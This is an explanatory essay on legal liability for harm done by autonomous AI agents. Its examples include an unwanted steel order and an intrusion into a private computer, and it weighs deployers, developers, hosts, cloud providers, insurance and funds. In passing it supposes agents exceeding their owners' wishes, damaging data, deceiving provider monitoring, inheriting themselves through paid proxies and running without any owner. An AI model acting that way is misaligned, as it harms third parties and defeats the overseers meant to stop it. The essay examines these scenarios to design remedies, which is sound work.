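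If the example agent had belonged to an A-corp, the manufacturer could have sued the A-corp under its registered number and traced its owner. But the manufacturer's chance of being paid would have depended on how much money the A-corp had. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had put in. For example, an A-corp with $50,000 might face a gamble with equal chances of making $100,000 or causing strangers $1 million of harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $450,000 on average. Since it can lose only $50,000, it would gain $25,000 on average, and an agent that responds to incentives would take the gamble.

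Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company is underfunded, mixes its money with theirs or hides fraud. But each victim would have to win a difficult lawsuit, perhaps abroad, and an owner can empty the A-corp before the lawsuit starts. The proposal also lacks a minimum capital requirement, which would be a simpler protection. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) object to the whole approach. They warn that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what their agents do.

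Some people would never register their agents. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure won't be enough, because accident victims don't choose whom they deal with, dishonest agents can lie, and some businesses prefer not to know who their customers are. They would require registration for agents that take significant actions, and might hold businesses jointly liable for failing to check. Under such a rule, the manufacturer in Brazil might be at fault for accepting an emailed order, even though it had no way to tell an agent had written it. Arbel and colleagues also expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing. That may be true when they buy from large cloud companies, but the example agent already buys its computing from strangers with cryptocurrency.

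### The principal and the deployer

Under current law the Delaware company is the obvious defendant. It chose to let software place orders without review, it would have kept the profit from good orders, and it could have set a spending limit. The manufacturer had no part in those choices.

The company might reply that it never agreed to buy the parts because nobody there wanted them. Anthropic expressed a similar doubt in its filing for a stock-market listing, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), calling it "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions bind its user. The law is clearer for ordinary purchases. Delaware and nearly every other US state have adopted a uniform act under which a program can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that under Indian law an order binds the deployer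 if the agent was the deployer's instrument and acted within its scope. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Mistakes don't necessarily release the company either. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price, because the programmer who benefited had not known, when writing the program, that the other side would be trading by mistake. Those programs always gave the same output for the same input, so a court might treat a language model differently.

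Even if the manufacturer wins, it can't claim the full price for parts it never finishes. Brazil and the United States belong to the UN convention on international sales, which normally covers orders like this. The convention requires the seller to limit its own loss, so the manufacturer can't charge for steel it cuts after the company cancels. If the manufacturer has spent $100,000, expected a profit of $60,000 and can resell the steel for $50,000, it can claim $110,000.

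The principal and the deployer can also be different parties. Suppose the Delaware company had hired a purchasing firm in Spain to run the agent. Under US agency law, the company must honour the order if it authorised the firm to buy, and the firm must honour it too if it never revealed that it was buying for someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law as a guide to when the people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents should be liable, but doesn't apply it to the agents directly.

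The woman in Lisbon would have to prove that the company was careless, for example in letting the agent connect to unknown computers. Criminal law might not help her. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the article, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable".

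### The model's developer and the program's author

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives an economic argument for making AI providers pay for accidents even when they are not at fault. Accidents cost society least if the party that can avoid them most cheaply has to pay for them. Users often can't spot a defect in a model, and can't repair it if they do. The provider can test and change the model, so it should pay. Providers reply that they can't anticipate what users will do with a model, so they can't estimate the risk. They can limit the risk by contract, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who its users are.

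The argument for holding developers liable is convincing when a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, that they could have tested for before release. It is weak for the steel order, which the Delaware company could have prevented by reading one email. A developer can't recall published weights, but it knew that when it published them, so being unable to recall them is a poor excuse for harm it could have foreseen.

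Product liability is the branch of law most likely to reach developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

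These rules would help the woman in Lisbon, because the directive covers the destruction of private data, but not the manufacturer, because only natural persons can claim. The only other harms the directive covers are injury and damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who wrote the agent program and gave it away would be exempt. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services has a much weaker case. Anyone who substantially modifies a model and then supplies it or puts it into service also becomes a manufacturer. The definition of manufacturer also includes people who develop a product for their own use, so the Delaware company might be liable as the agent program's manufacturer if it wrote the program itself and first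 ran it commercially in Germany.

If the manufacturer of a product is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. This works well for physical goods, but software that a customer downloads directly from a foreign website may have no importer or EU representative.

A developer is more likely to be liable if the program hides what it does. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if an agent starts sub-agents the user can't see, the developer can't blame the user for failing to intervene. If a user deliberately gives an agent harmful instructions, the developer may no longer be responsible, but might still share liability for making a tool so easy to exploit.

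### Hosts and network participants

Whether a machine's owner is liable for what runs on it depends partly on whether the owner is more like a telephone company or a newspaper. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that a telephone company isn't liable for its customers' words because it only carries them, while a newspaper is liable for what it chooses to print. In June 2026 a German court treated Google like a newspaper for its AI search summaries and rejected its defence that users could check the answers for themselves.

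A model host also produces the text it sends, which could be a reason to hold it liable, but its role differs from Google's. Google published the summaries as part of its own service, while a host that runs an open-weight model returns text to a customer's program, which determines how it is used. An owner whose machine holds only a few of the model's layers doesn't even have a finished sentence to check.

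The German server firm has more specific protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for what it stores for a customer if it doesn't know of anything illegal and acts quickly once it does. Lawmakers wrote this rule for stored content, and it's less clear how far it covers the actions of a running program. The manufacturer's first email to the firm would still matter, because a host that ignores a clear warning can lose its protection. A US law known as Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that others provide, but courts haven't settled how it applies to AI agents.

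In the United States, warning a provider may have even less effect. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. Cox had received more than 163,000 notices in two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability* (2026). The court held that a provider must have intended the infringement, not just known about it. A copyright owner can show intent only if the provider encouraged the infringement or designed the service for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

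The *Cox* ruling concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle whether a host was negligent when an agent damaged somebody's computer. McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* says the reasoning may extend to other general-purpose services. Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but warned that the court may have gone too far in limiting liability.

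The machine owners in the example agent's network are poor defendants because they didn't know about the order and may each have earned a fraction of a cent from it. The people who govern such a network and share its profits are better defendants. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the claim that Lido, an organisation run by the holders of a crypto token, was a general partnership and that several large investors were partners in it. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts. The ruling came early in the case and concerned losses on the token, not harm by an agent, but it shows that running a network without a company can increase its members' legal risk.

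### Making cloud providers liable for rogue agents

Some AI safety researchers want cloud providers to be legally liable for harm done by rogue agents on their machines. Every agent runs on a machine that its owner can switch off. An owner who would have to pay for the harm has a reason to look for dangerous agents and stop them quickly. If many countries had similar laws, the providers together would act as a decentralised off-switch.

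The main weakness of holding providers liable is that, even with a reason to look, they often can't see what they would be liable for. A trusted execution environment hides the customer's work from the provider, and an agent program that calls a model elsewhere looks like any other small program. A capable agent might also deceive the provider's monitoring.

A provider that can't inspect its customers can still refuse to serve them. Suppose it makes $50 from each rented server, and one server in 100,000 hosts an agent that does $1 million of harm, for which the provider must pay. The expected cost is $10 per server, so the provider keeps renting. If the rate among customers who pay in cryptocurrency is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $100, and the provider does better to refuse everyone who pays that way. It would turn away 9,999 harmless customers for each harmful one, and the harmful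 one could move to a provider abroad.

Holding a provider liable for ignoring a specific, credible warning would be fairer, because by then it knows which server to look at. A provider that chose not to record who its customer was could also be liable. Neither rule requires providers to read anyone's data.

### When one of the parties is missing

According to Stanciuc, the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law than on new rules. The two main proposals in Congress differ on fault. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they didn't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, while Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make even careful developers liable for harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing to make users liable as well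 as makers, with criminal as well as civil liability. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive meant to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

Fault-based liability gives people a reason to be careful, but if everyone was careful, the victim bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether it suits agents at all if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but still has to identify a defendant. Making deployers strictly liable would not help the woman in Lisbon if nobody knew who the deployer was.

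Victims are better protected when each liable party can be made to pay for the whole harm. Suppose the harm is $1 million, and a court finds the deployer 60% responsible, the program's author 25% and a host 15%. If each pays only its own share and the deployer has vanished, the victim gets $400,000. Under joint and several liability, which the EU directive applies to everyone it holds liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full $1 million from either the author or the host. However, this means a host that was 15% responsible could end up paying everything.

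*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to who could best prevent, monitor or control each risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for missing logs and for actions outside the agent's permissions, and the account holder for malicious instructions. A website the agent uses would be responsible for its own poor basic security. This is a sensible way to divide liability among parties who are present, but the paper doesn't specify who pays an absent party's share.

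Compulsory insurance and deposits secure money before anything goes wrong. Xu compares both with "sponsor liability", under which an agent's creator or operator pays for everything. He recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually to insurance and deposits, because sponsors who fear liability will keep tight control of their agents. That control is an argument for sponsor liability for anyone worried about stopping agents.

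Deposits large enough to be useful are expensive. If 1,000 agents each had to lock up $1 million, the total would be $1 billion. If 1% of the agents each caused $1 million of harm every year, insurance would cost about $10,000 per agent per year, plus the insurer's expenses. But insurers rely on accidents being mostly independent. If all 1,000 agents used the same model, one defect could produce 1,000 claims in a week, and insurers would probably raise their prices or exclude such defects from coverage.

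| Rule | Deployer unknown | Deployer known, but abroad or bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Victim must prove that somebody else was careless | Victim may win a judgment and collect nothing |
| Strict liability for deployers | Nobody pays | Victim may win a judgment and collect nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Any other liable party pays in full | Any other liable party pays in full |
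| Compulsory insurance | Pays only if a policy can be matched to the agent | Insurer pays up to the policy's limit |
| Deposit | Pays up to the deposit, if the victim can find it | Pays up to the deposit |

Insurance and deposit requirements fail when an owner ignores them, so somebody has to check that the owner has complied before the agent can act. *Delegation Rights* proposes that high-risk providers show insurance or a bond before their agents are certified. Deposits on a blockchain also need a judge, because the software holding the money can't determine whether an order for steel was a mistake.

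### Agents without an owner

An owner's death or dissolution doesn't cancel existing debts. If the agent belonged to one person, creditors could claim against that person's estate. If the Delaware company is a corporation, victims can generally still sue it for three years after it dissolves, and a court can appoint somebody to manage its remaining property. That person could also stop the agent if the keys survive. But the agent might cause new harm after the estate has been divided or the three years have ended.

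Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard from 2035 that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. When an official register recorded the owner's death, the heir could claim the agent. If no heir did, registered humans would vote on a new owner, and if the vote failed, the agent would become common property. They warn that the standard could give criminals a reason to kill an owner, or to bribe officials to declare a living one dead. An agent could also pay people to pose as its heir and so inherit itself, which would leave a human owner on the register but nobody a court could make pay.

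The law on animals offers a better model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares releasing an agent with letting a dangerous animal loose, and suggests a law based on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species pays for the harm it does even if the keeper wasn't careless. Under the act, the last keeper of an abandoned animal also remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. A similar rule for agents would stop deployers from escaping liability by throwing away the keys. For other animals, the keeper is liable only if they knew of the danger, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an agent may never have misbehaved before.

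If nobody knows who owns the agent, its wallet may be the only asset to claim from. US authorities can bring a case against property itself when its owner is unknown, and they have done so with bitcoin. To collect, they need the wallet's private key, or an issuer willing to freeze the coins and hand over their value. The money recovered should first cover the cost of stopping the agent.

The agent's wallet will often be empty, and the agent has to be stopped before a court can decide who pays. The United States faced a similar problem with abandoned toxic sites. Its Superfund law lets the government clean up a site first and sue the polluters afterwards, and taxes on chemicals and oil help to pay when no polluter can. A levy on compute providers could fund emergency stops in the same way. If ownerless agents cost $50 million a year and the providers' annual revenue was $500 billion, a levy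 of 0.01% would cover the cost. Providers that don't check their customers should pay a higher rate, because they make it easier for owners to disappear.

The same fund could pay victims. Every EU country already has a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, usually with money from insurers. The EU's product liability directive lets countries set up similar schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody can be held liable or the liable company no longer exists.

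A fund that paid every claim would attract fraud, since anyone could blame a loss on an untraceable agent. For this reason, EU countries may refuse to pay for property damage by unidentified vehicles unless somebody was also seriously injured. A fund for agents could require evidence such as logs, and give people priority over businesses. The woman in Lisbon should then be able to claim if her computer's records show the intrusion. The manufacturer has a weaker case, because it could have asked for a deposit before buying the steel.
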